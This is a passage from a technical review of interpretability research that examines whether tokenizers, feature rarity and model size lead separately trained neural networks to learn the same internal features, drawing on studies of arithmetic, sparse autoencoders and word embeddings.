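$$-\log p(5) - \log p(7 \mid 5) - \log p(8 \mid 5,7)$$

with digit tokens. Suppose a model is certain of the 5 and the 7 but has to guess the last digit. The total loss is $\log 10$, about 2.3, in both cases. With digit tokens, all of it comes from the prediction of the last digit. With whole-number tokens, a single prediction covers all three digits, and the loss does not separate them. The model also has to learn that 578 and 579 have two digits in common, because each number starts with its own random vector.

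### Varying the input and the output separately

Ordinary language models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of input and output tokenization. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) separated them by training small Transformers on three-digit addition. Some networks read digits and others read whole numbers, and within each group some predicted digits and others predicted whole numbers.

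All the networks had four layers, about 3.4 million weights and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens. The loss covered only the answer. Baeumel and colleagues wrote numbers in reverse, units first, so that each digit of the answer depends only on digits of the same or lower place value. For each of the four combinations they trained 180 networks, using ten seeds for each of 18 settings of the learning rate and weight decay. The table gives the average accuracy of the five saved networks they chose from each combination for high accuracy.

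| Input | Output | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the output units. They base this on training curves at one setting of the learning rate and weight decay, where networks with the same output units had similar curves regardless of their input units. Networks that predicted digits learned quickly and reliably, and those that predicted whole numbers did not. The best networks in the table give weaker support for the conclusion. The two combinations that mix digits and whole numbers are almost equally accurate. Among networks that predict whole numbers,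 reading digits instead of whole numbers raises accuracy from 85.3 to 98.9 per cent, so the input units clearly matter too.

The internal differences follow the output tokens more closely. Networks that predict digits compute the answer one digit at a time, while networks that predict whole numbers compute all the digits at once. Baeumel and colleagues showed this by training linear probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the network begins its answer. In networks that predicted digits, the probes could identify the units digit, which comes first in the reversed order. After the last layer, they identified the tens digit only 11 to 12 per cent of the time and the hundreds digit 10 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In networks that predicted whole numbers, the probes could identify all three digits by the last layer, though the units digit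 was harder to identify if the network also took whole numbers as input.

Two networks can therefore both add almost perfectly and still represent different properties of the sum at the same point in the text. Part of this difference is in where a feature appears, since a network that predicts digits still has to compute the tens digit when it reaches that digit's position.

A network may also need information about a later digit to predict the current one. In the usual order, the first digit of 347 + 285 is 6 rather than 5 because the tens and units add up to more than 100. Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with numbers in this order. Probe accuracy on the second digit of the answer rose from 11 to 29 per cent for networks that read and predicted digits, and from 12 to 69 per cent for those that read whole numbers and predicted digits. The loss at the first digit depends only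 on that digit, so the networks represent the second because it helps them predict the first. The gap between 29 and 69 per cent shows that the input units can affect internal features even when the output units are the same.

Evidence from full-sized language models is less direct. Baeumel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models with multi-digit tokens have three separate pathways for the digits of a sum, while models with single-digit tokens have one. Each model uses the same tokenizer for its input and output, and the models differ in many other ways.

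### Why three-digit tokens favour the same features

The addition experiments of Fu and colleagues show how the prediction units can lead separate runs to the same features. They trained Transformers from random initial weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. The tokenizer cut long numbers into groups of three digits. Counting the groups from the right, a number $a$ is

$$a = 1000^2 a_2 + 1000\,a_1 + a_0$$

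and each group of the sum $c = a + b$ satisfies

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where the carry $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the groups to the right overflowed and 0 otherwise. For the last group there is nothing to the right, so $\gamma_0 = 0$. In 347,812 + 231,405, for example, the last groups add up to 1,217, which leaves 217 and a carry of 1. The next groups give 347 + 231 + 1 = 579, so the answer is 579,217. The model has to predict one group at a time, and each prediction is an addition modulo 1000.

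Some remainders make this easier because they are unaffected by the overflow. The last group of the answer is either $a_0 + b_0$ or 1,000 less. If $T$ divides 1000, subtracting 1,000 does not change the remainder modulo $T$, so

$$c_0 \bmod T = \big((a_0 \bmod T) + (b_0 \bmod T)\big) \bmod T$$

With $T = 10$, this is the rule that numbers ending in 2 and 5 have a sum ending in 7, whether or not the sum passes 1,000. The same rule holds for $T = 2$ and $T = 5$, but not for $T = 7$. The remainders of 812 and 405 modulo 7 are 0 and 6, which add up to 6, but the last three digits of 812 + 405 form 217, which is a multiple of 7.

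The same restriction applies to networks that place numbers on circles, like those trained on addition modulo 113. If a circle turns by a fraction $\nu$ of a full turn from one number to the next, its term in the score of an answer $c_0$ is

$$\cos 2\pi\nu(a_0 + b_0 - c_0)$$

After an overflow, the correct answer makes the bracket equal to 1,000, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if $1000\nu$ is a whole number. This is true for circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but not for one with a period of 7.

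Fu and colleagues' models used the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score possible outputs, so structure that helps with prediction also shapes the embeddings. Training with two seeds and two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, produced the same peaks in the spectrum, and linear probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When Fu and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a circle, the angle predicted the last digit correctly 84 per cent of the time.

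The derivation shows that these remainders are useful, but it does not prove that training must find them. Fu and colleagues argue that addition modulo 1000 pushes the embeddings toward high power at the frequency 1/1000 and its multiples, and that this gives some power to every period that divides 1000. But for a table of 1,000 numbers, those frequencies account for all the variance in the embeddings, so a network could in principle place nearly all of it at periods other than 2, 5 and 10.

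### Sums that fit in one token

Fu and colleagues also trained models on sums of at most 999, so that both numbers and the answer were single tokens. No sum overflows, so the training examples are the same in ordinary arithmetic, modulo 1000 and modulo 1111. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 in all three. The bracket in the cosine formula is now always zero for the correct answer, so a circle with any period gives that answer the maximum score. The data therefore don't determine the period, which is a case of underspecification.

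The results differed from run to run. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one seed produced a model that memorised the training sums and later learned to add new ones, while the other produced a model that never did better than chance on new sums. Remainders were not linearly separable in any of these models, even the one that learned to add. The circular probe was right 11 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent on a model trained with longer numbers.

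The two tasks differ in more than their tokens. There are only 500,500 pairs of numbers with a sum of at most 999, and the models trained on them about 1,000 times. Sums of nine-digit numbers offer far more examples, which could by itself make the outcome more consistent. Fu and colleagues therefore compared two tokenizers on six-digit addition. The model developed the usual peaks and separable remainders with three-digit tokens, but neither with tokens for whole six-digit numbers. This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, but the control isn't perfect, because with hundreds of thousands of number tokens, the model sees each one much less often in training.

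Changing the tokenizer can thus change which features a network learns and how much the random seed matters. With three-digit tokens, networks trained with different seeds and optimisers had the same separable remainders, while with single-token sums the spectrum depended on the seed and the optimiser. The evidence is still thin, with only two seeds per optimiser. The agreement also covers only which remainders a linear probe can read, so the individual directions may still differ.

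### Other number bases

If the remainders come from the way numbers are written, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Linearly separable remainders |
|---|---|
| 10 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

The result for base 15 is strong evidence that Transformers have no general tendency to learn the periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues explain all three results with the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5, and one modulo 15 to a pair modulo 3 and 5, so a network can split the problem into smaller independent ones. No such split exists for 16, because it is a power of a single prime, $2^4$.

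The overflow argument alone does not explain these results. Remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 are also unaffected by overflow in base 16, because these numbers divide 16, yet the model did not learn them. All three results are consistent with the model learning such remainders only when the base splits into coprime factors, but only one of the three bases cannot be split this way. Base 12, which splits into 3 and 4, and base 9, which does not split, would be useful further tests.

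### Tokenizers and ordinary text

The effect of a tokenizer is harder to predict for ordinary text than for addition, which has exact rules. But a model cannot represent a property that its tokenizer removes. For example, the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, converts decorative Unicode characters, such as letters in circles, to plain ones. A model trained with it receives the same tokens for both and cannot learn a feature that distinguishes them.

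To measure the effects of tokenizers more generally, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about a billion weights besides its embeddings, and all were trained on text from the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The models also started with the same weights. To match the embeddings, Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave each string the same initial vector in every model that has a token for it.

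They then tested the models on simple questions, such as the capital of France, and on altered versions with typing errors, missing accents or unusual formatting. For each model they calculated the relative loss of accuracy,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

The average loss ranged from 0.17 with TokenMonster, a tokenizer built only from English text, to 0.27 with Tekken. Decorative Unicode characters caused a loss of 0.51 to 0.61 in 13 of the models but only 0.11 in the one with XGLM's tokenizer. Model size made less difference. Models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights had average losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22.

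These results concern behaviour, and a model can lose accuracy on misspelt words without having different features for correctly spelt ones. The models also trained on different amounts of text, which makes it harder to attribute their differences to the tokenizer. Each model processed 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer ByT5 and 471 with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. The main set had only one model per tokenizer, so small differences between models could also come from the random seed.

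*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how adding one token to the vocabulary changes the probability a model gives to the corresponding string. If "hello" has its own token, the model predicts it in one step. Otherwise it may have to predict "he" and then "llo". Simply comparing strings that have their own token with strings that do not would be misleading, because tokenizers usually give tokens to the more common strings.

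Lesci and colleagues used the way common tokenizers build their vocabularies. The algorithm adds one token at a time, in order of a score such as frequency, and stops at a chosen size, for example 32,000. The last strings to get a token and the first to miss out are much alike, so a sudden change in the model's predictions at the cutoff is probably due to the tokenizer. If $Y_1(v)$ is the average log-probability of string $v$ when it has its own token, and $Y_0(v)$ the average when it does not, the effect they estimate is

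$$\psi = \mathbb{E}[Y_1(v) - Y_0(v)]$$

In models with fewer than 100 million weights, the effect was as large as 2.88, which means that giving a string its own token made it about 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million weights, the effect was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff and may differ for very common words.

Lesci and colleagues also prove that the effect would be zero if both models predicted text perfectly. Differences in behaviour due to the tokenizer therefore result from imperfect learning, and the smaller effect in the larger models is consistent with this. The proof does not cover features. Two perfect models with different tokenizers would give every string the same probability, but one would still have to compute in one step what the other computes in several.

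How a tokenizer groups digits matters outside the addition experiments too. The derivation for three-digit tokens requires groups counted from the right, as in 1|337. Some tokenizers count from the left and produce 133|7, so a group's place value depends on the length of the number. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) proposes a score for how closely a tokenizer's boundaries match groups counted from the right. Meister trained language models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that measures of this kind, including some for other parts of text such as line breaks, correlated with task accuracy. Like the other studies of ordinary text, this one measured the models' performance but did not examine their features.

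### Comparing features across tokenizers

Matching features by correlation requires the activations of two networks on the same inputs. For language models, an input normally means a token in its context. If one tokenizer has a token for "unbelievable" and another splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", the first model has one activation vector for the word and the second has three, none of which is the obvious counterpart of the first model's vector. The models' outputs can't be compared by KL divergence either, because that requires both models to have the same set of possible next tokens. The identifiability theorem of Roeder and colleagues has the same requirement, so it does not apply here.

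For outputs there is a good remedy, which is to compare the probabilities of strings of characters. If $\iota(\mathbf{v})$ is the text obtained by joining the tokens in a sequence $\mathbf{v}$, the probability of a text $\mathbf{c}$ is

$$p(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_{\mathbf{v}:\,\iota(\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{c}} p(\mathbf{v})$$

The sum covers every way of splitting the text into tokens, and researchers usually approximate it. Meister used bits per byte, which is $-\log_2 p(\mathbf{c})$ divided by the number of bytes in the text. This measure can be compared across models with different tokenizers, but two models with equal scores may still make different predictions.

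Features are harder to compare. One approach is to test both models for a property chosen in advance, as Fu and colleagues did with linear probes for remainders. This doesn't require matching token positions between the models, but each model must represent the inputs in a comparable way. They therefore used numbers that are single tokens. GPT-2 has a token for 819 of the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Llama 3 has one for all 1,000.

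*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of four language models with different tokenizers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. The program goes through the same text in all four models, extending whichever stretch of tokens is shortest until all four stretches cover exactly the same characters. It then takes each model's activations at the last token of its stretch. These activations can be compared because all four models have processed the same text by that point.

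Ognev and colleagues used these activations to train one sparse autoencoder for all four models. Each latent has its own encoder vector and direction in every model, but all four models share the same active latents during training. The shared autoencoder explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average when each model chose its active latents independently, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate autoencoders. The correlation between each latent's activations in different models was 1.8 times as high as for latents that Ognev and colleagues matched across separate autoencoders after training.

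So models with different tokenizers have enough in common for one dictionary to describe them almost as well as four. The correlations are weaker evidence that the models learned the same features, because the training objective encourages agreement by requiring each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own. The method also leaves out any token that ends where another model's token does not. A model that splits "unbelievable" into three tokens may have features for the unfinished word, and these are the features that a model with a single token for the word is most likely to lack.

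The four models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tokenizer. TokSuite's models would be better suited to isolating it. Researchers could match latents at aligned positions between two of these models, then between two models with the same tokenizer but different seeds. Any additional mismatch in the first pair would be evidence that the tokenizer changes the features themselves.

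## Rare features

A larger vocabulary makes each token rarer, which gives a network fewer chances to learn from it. A network also has few chances to learn any other property that few training examples contain. Rare properties hardly affect average accuracy, so if separate runs agree on common properties but not on rare ones, rarity could help explain why equally accurate networks have different features.

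### Rare tokens, rare properties and rarely active latents

A property is rare if few inputs have it, even if the tokens that express it are common. For example, "not" and "impossible" are both common words, but "not impossible" is much less common, and a network has to detect the combination to recognise the double negative. A token that is rare in the training text can also have a common property, such as being a surname.

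How often a latent activates depends on the sparse autoencoder as well as on the text. If a small dictionary has one latent for the names of months and a larger one has twelve, each of the twelve activates less often than the single latent, even with the same text and network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents activate less often than stable ones, but they varied only the autoencoder's seed, so their result doesn't show that separately trained networks differ in which rare properties they represent.

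### Few updates and a small effect on the loss

Suppose a property occurs in 10 training examples and a run takes 100,000 steps. At most 10 updates can respond to the property. The remaining 99,990 or more may still change the weights that detect it, and their examples provide no signal to restore those weights.

Detecting a rare property also lowers the average loss very little, even if it helps a great deal when the property occurs. If the property occurs on one token in a million and detecting it lowers the loss on that token by 5, the average loss falls by 0.000005. If another property occurs on one token in a hundred and detecting it lowers the loss by only 0.01 each time, the average loss falls by 0.0001, which is 20 times as much.

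If a rare property appears 10 times in a corpus, two runs that each pass through the corpus once train on the same 10 examples, so a difference in sampling can't explain why only one learns the property. The runs can differ in when those examples appear and in what the network has learned by then, which also depends on its initial weights.

The timing of training examples varies more for rare properties than for common ones. If 10 examples fall at random points in a run, the chance that none comes in the last fifth is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the chance is practically zero. This could matter because of weight decay. Suppose weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.003 per cent at each step of a 100,000-step run. If the last examples of a property come at step 5,000 and nothing later reinforces the weights they produced, those weights shrink to about 6 per cent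 of their size by the end, but if the last examples come at step 95,000, the weights keep about 86 per cent.

### Competition for dimensions

A layer has a fixed number of dimensions, usually far fewer than the properties that would help the network predict text. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of properties into fewer dimensions and then recover it. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five properties of unequal importance. When all five were present in every input, the network stored the two most important in a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each property was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

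Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works because two features with overlapping directions interfere only when both are present. If two independent features each occur in one input in a thousand, they occur together in one input in a million. Rare features therefore interfere less with others, but the network also benefits less from storing them.

With superposition, more of what a network learns depends on the random seed. A network can arrange five equally common and important properties around a pentagon in 12 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. All 12 work equally well, so the initial weights can determine which properties end up next to each other and interfere most.

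A model with one dimension and two properties shows why chance advantages last longer when properties are rare. Let A occur in a share $p_A$ of inputs and B in a share $p_B$, never together. The network stores the number $h = ux_A + vx_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise, and recovers the two properties as $uh$ and $vh$. The average squared error is

$$p_A\big[(1-u^2)^2 + u^2v^2\big] + p_B\big[(1-v^2)^2 + u^2v^2\big]$$

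Storing only A, with $u=1$ and $v=0$, leaves an error of $p_B$. Storing only B leaves an error of $p_A$. If A is more common, the network should store A. But suppose that the initial weights or some early examples of B have led it to store B, so that $v$ is 1 and $u$ is only 0.01. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent then multiplies $u$ by about

$$1 + 2\eta(p_A - p_B)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $p_A=0.02$ and $p_B=0.01$, the factor is 1.002, and A replaces B within a few thousand steps. If both properties are a hundred times rarer, the factor is 1.00002. After 100,000 steps, $u$ has grown only to about 0.07, and the network still stores B. A run in which A had the early advantage would store A. The optimiser Adam might weaken this effect, because it enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are usually small.

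### Evidence about timing

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how often a model has to see facts before it represents them in a simple way. They used 25 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. For each kind, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map,

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

where $s$ is the model's activation vector for the subject, such as France, and $o$ is the vector from which it predicts the object, Paris. They tested the map by using it to edit $s$ so that the model would name the object of a different example. The score is the share of cases in which this worked.

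Merullo and colleagues also counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. For two OLMo models, they did this at eight points in training. The average count for a kind of fact correlated at 0.82 with its score. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 2,000 in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and 4,000 in the 1-billion-weight OLMo model. The stage of training made little difference. Facts that were common enough already had good linear maps after the first 41 billion of 2 trillion tokens.

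Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, provide further evidence against a strong effect of timing. They trained five models with 124 million weights, each with a different seed and data order, and tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens. The loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and many of these changes came at the same stage in all five runs. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 per cent of the other tokens' curves. Since every run saw the data in a different order, the order can't have caused the shared changes. Chang and colleagues also cite Biderman and colleagues (2023), who found that the step at which a model sees an example doesn't affect whether it memorises it.

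These results make timing a less likely explanation for properties that occur thousands of times, but they don't rule it out for a property that occurs ten times, where chance affects timing most. Merullo and colleagues also averaged their counts over many facts and didn't compare models trained from different seeds.

### Four phases of convergence and divergence

The most direct evidence that rarity affects agreement between runs comes from the predictions of language models. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the similarity of two runs after a given text $s_{<t}$ by the negative KL divergence between their predictions for the next token,

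$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})\big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two models that differ only in their seeds. The measure is 0 if the predictions are identical and becomes more negative as they diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over the contexts of 4,662 tokens from the validation part of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They took five seeds from PolyPythias at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) and compared them at intervals from step 0 to step 128,000. Training went through four phases.

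| Phase | Steps | Similarity between runs | State of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | hardly changes | give all tokens similar probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | rises steeply | learn how common each token is |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | falls steeply | begin to use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | become better at using earlier text |

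The models' average loss fell throughout, even while their predictions diverged. To see how this is possible, suppose four words could come next, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Two untrained models both give each word 0.25. After some training, one gives 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other gives 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. Each model's expected loss has fallen from 1.39 to 0.98, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.63.

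Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as before training. The last phase began around the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, though the only evidence is that the two events coincide. They also warn that the learning rate was still warming up during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern.

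The Pythia models showed a similar pattern when choosing the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also diverged and then slowly reconverged. MultiBERT has no saved versions between steps 0 and 20,000, so the earlier phases could not be checked.

Fehlauer and colleagues then grouped the contexts by the token that actually came next. During the phase of sharp divergence, the runs stayed fairly similar for frequent tokens but diverged strongly for infrequent ones, where they ended less alike than they started. Predictions also differed more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as determiners and pronouns. Even in the largest models, the runs ended no more alike on nouns than they started.

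Untrained models agree because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so ending further apart than they started doesn't mean that the runs lost shared knowledge. They may have learned different things about the contexts of rare tokens, or learned the same things and become confident to different degrees.

### Frequency, word class and predictability

Rare tokens are often nouns, and they are usually hard to predict, so either of these facts might explain why runs disagree on them. To separate some of the influences, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a linear regression at each stage of training,

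$$\mathrm{conv} \approx \alpha\log(\text{frequency}) + \beta_{\text{class}} + \gamma_{\text{previous class}} + \delta_{\text{size}}$$

where the last three terms allow for the word class of the token, the word class of the token before it, and the size of the model. The coefficient $\alpha$ was close to zero at first, reached about 0.05 near step 256 and remained positive. If the logarithm is natural, this means that a token 100 times as rare has a KL divergence about 0.23 higher for the same word classes and model size. The values that Fehlauer and colleagues list for individual tokens range from 0.01 to 2.87.

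Word class therefore doesn't account for the whole effect of frequency. But the regression leaves out predictability, which Fehlauer and colleagues examined separately. Runs agreed closely on tokens that the finished models predicted with near certainty. Among the other tokens, agreement depended little on how predictable they were. This comparison didn't hold frequency constant, so it can't show whether frequency or predictability matters more.

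Chang and colleagues measured how far apart each token's five learning curves were, then used properties of the token and its context to explain the variation in this distance. Frequency explained 19.5 per cent of the variation. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens, a simple measure of predictability, explained another 4.2 percentage points, and word class and position within a word added 2.6. All the predictors together explained 28.1 per cent.

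Chang and colleagues entered frequency first, so it received credit for everything it shares with predictability. Their figures make it possible to calculate the result of reversing the order. Let $r_F$ and $r_G$ be the correlations of variability between runs with log-frequency and with log-predictability. The first is $-\sqrt{0.195} = -0.442$, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.632 with each other. Then

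$$r_G = (-0.442)(0.632) - \sqrt{0.042}\,\sqrt{1-0.632^2} \approx -0.438$$

Predictability alone would therefore explain $0.438^2$, or 19.2 per cent, of the variance, and frequency would add only 4.5 percentage points. About 15 of the points first attributed to frequency could be due to either frequency or predictability. Frequency may still be the underlying cause, since a model has fewer chances to learn how to predict a rare token, but the regression can't establish this.

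Both studies compare outputs rather than features. Two models may disagree about a rare chemical name because only one has a feature for that kind of chemical, or because both lack the feature and spread their guesses differently.

### The instability of word embeddings

Researchers studied an earlier form of this question with word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it. These studies usually compare each word's nearest neighbours in two sets of embeddings, so they examine representations directly.

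Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the fraction of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of embeddings have in common. When they trained word2vec embeddings three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random initialisation, two runs shared on average four of the ten neighbours of "international". In another collection of text, rare words were usually less stable than common ones, but stability varied widely among words of medium frequency.

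Word frequency was a weak predictor of stability in their main analysis, which covered 2,521 words, seven collections of text and three embedding methods. Frequency alone explained 0.8 per cent of the variation. All the predictors together explained 30.1 per cent, and removing frequency did not change this figure.

This is a poor test of whether rarity makes runs with different seeds disagree. Many of the comparisons were between different collections or methods, which created variation that a word's frequency could not explain. The analysis included only words that occurred in all seven collections, which excluded many rare ones. It also used raw counts, so it treated a rise from 10 to 110 occurrences like a rise from 10,000 to 10,100.

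Other predictors may also have stood in for frequency. The point at which a word first appears in the training text had the largest weights, and words that first appeared later were less stable. Wendlandt and colleagues took this as evidence that the order of training matters. But if occurrences are spread at random, a word that occurs 10 times first appears about 9 per cent of the way through the text on average, and a word that occurs 1,000 times appears after 0.1 per cent. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) makes the general objection that most of the factors proposed to explain instability, including word class and the size of the collection, are related to frequency.

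In *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) trained word2vec five times on each of three collections of about 100 million words, changing only the random choices in training. On average, 16 to 18 per cent of a word's 25 nearest neighbours differed between two runs. The rarest and the most common words varied more than those in between. Common but unstable words included "gene" and "protein" in biology articles and "make" in general English.

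Rarity can't explain the instability of common words. Pierrejean and Tanguy found that words with many meanings and varied contexts were somewhat less stable, perhaps because word2vec represents every use of a word with one vector. The best predictor of stability was a word's similarity to its nearest neighbour, which accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation. Words with a very close neighbour tended to keep the same neighbours between runs.

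Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested timing and sampling separately. They trained 50 sets of embeddings under each of three conditions, using four methods and six document collections. In the first condition, every run received the same documents in the same order. In the second, the order changed from run to run. In the third, each run drew its documents at random with replacement, so some documents appeared several times and others not at all.

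Changing the order of the documents added little to the variation already present with a fixed order, but changing which documents appeared added much more. Drawing with replacement from a large collection leaves out any given document about 37 per cent of the time. If a defendant's name occurs 30 times in one court opinion and nowhere else, it will therefore appear in a run's training data either not at all or at least 30 times. Antoniak and Mimno expected such words to be especially sensitive to the choice of documents.

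Their results suggest that differences in sampling, when they exist, matter more than differences in timing. However, they examined only 20 prominent words from each collection and removed words with fewer than 20 occurrences. Pierrejean and Tanguy excluded words with fewer than 100, so neither study tested words that occur fewer than 20 times.

### Whether rare features recur less often

No published study appears to settle whether rare features recur less often than common ones in separately trained networks. Studies of sparse autoencoders relate how often latents activate to how often they recur, but mostly within one network. Studies of language models' predictions compare separate networks but do not examine their features.

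The PolyPythias models would allow a better test. Researchers could group the latents from two runs by how often they activate and compare each group's match rate with its same-network baseline. If the gap widened as latents became rarer, the networks themselves would probably differ more in their rare features. The comparison would need a large sample of text, because a latent that activates on one token in 100,000 is active only about ten times in a million tokens, so a few tokens could determine whether it passes a correlation threshold of 0.7.

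Even this test would not separate frequency from word class and predictability. To vary frequency alone, researchers could invent a property, insert examples of it into the training text 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and train models from several seeds at each count. They could also test the effect of timing by keeping the count fixed and moving the examples to different stages of training.

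## Whether larger networks converge

A network may fail to learn a rare property because it has too few dimensions to represent every useful property. A larger network has more room for useful features but also more ways to arrange them, so increasing size could make networks either more or less alike.

The question of whether larger networks converge has several versions, and evidence on one doesn't settle the others. "Larger" can mean more weights, more training data or a longer training run, and published models usually combine all three. The networks compared may be two runs of one model with different random seeds, or different models, even one trained on images and one on text. An image model and a language model could grow more alike because both learn more about the world, while two runs of either one stayed as different as before.

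### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence comes from Huh and colleagues, who propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world that produces them corresponds to the objects.

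Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models. Those that transferred well to many other tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. They then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, where chance is about 0.01, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

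A correlation across published models can't show what causes the similarity. Huh and colleagues propose an explanation based on three premises, which concern tasks, capacity and simplicity.

### More tasks leave fewer solutions

Every training example and every task is a constraint on the network. If $S_i$ is the set of representations that are good enough for task $i$, the representations that serve all $N$ tasks form the set

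$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N$$

and adding a task can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once, because it rewards knowledge of grammar, facts and arithmetic. General models should therefore have fewer solutions to choose from than specialised ones.

However, reducing the number of possible solutions does not necessarily make the remaining ones more similar. Suppose four representations solve the existing tasks and lie at 0, 4, 6 and 10 on a scale of some property. If a new task rules out the middle two, the average distance between two different solutions rises from 5.3 to 10.

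Training on more tasks can force two networks to represent the same information, but it does not force them to use the same directions or distances in activation space. For any number of tasks, an invertible linear map of the shared activations leaves every output unchanged if each task's weights undo the map.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) offers a partial reply, arguing that task diversity drives convergence as long as the tasks together span the space of the underlying data. Huh and colleagues had suggested that energy limits might make specialised systems diverge, but the 2024 paper argues that such limits could instead help networks converge by removing activity that the tasks don't need. This would address the second objection better than extra tasks do, because an energy limit applies to the activations as well as the outputs. The premise of diverse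 tasks hardly applies to narrow systems, and Huh and colleagues accept that a network for predicting protein structures and one for driving a car may have little in common.

### Larger networks can reach better solutions

The second premise depends on the assumption that the training objective has one best representation. Small networks may be unable to compute it, so two of them may learn different approximations. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to compute the best representation. If training finds it, two large networks will have the same representation even if their architectures differ.

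But a larger network can also compute more of the other functions that fit the data, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, so capacity alone does not imply convergence. The assumption of a single best representation may also be false. For addition modulo 113, all 56 frequencies are equally good, and a network that can compute any of them still ends up with a particular set.

Extra capacity can make networks more alike when it gives each one room to learn every useful feature, as in the network trained on arithmetic modulo 23 that learned all 11 frequencies. It may not do so if learning one feature rules out another, or if the network still lacks room for them all.

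### Training prefers simple solutions

Huh and colleagues address the problem of extra solutions with their third premise, that deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data. This tendency comes partly from explicit penalties such as weight decay and partly from how training works. If it grows with network size, a larger network will find one of the simplest solutions despite having more to choose from.

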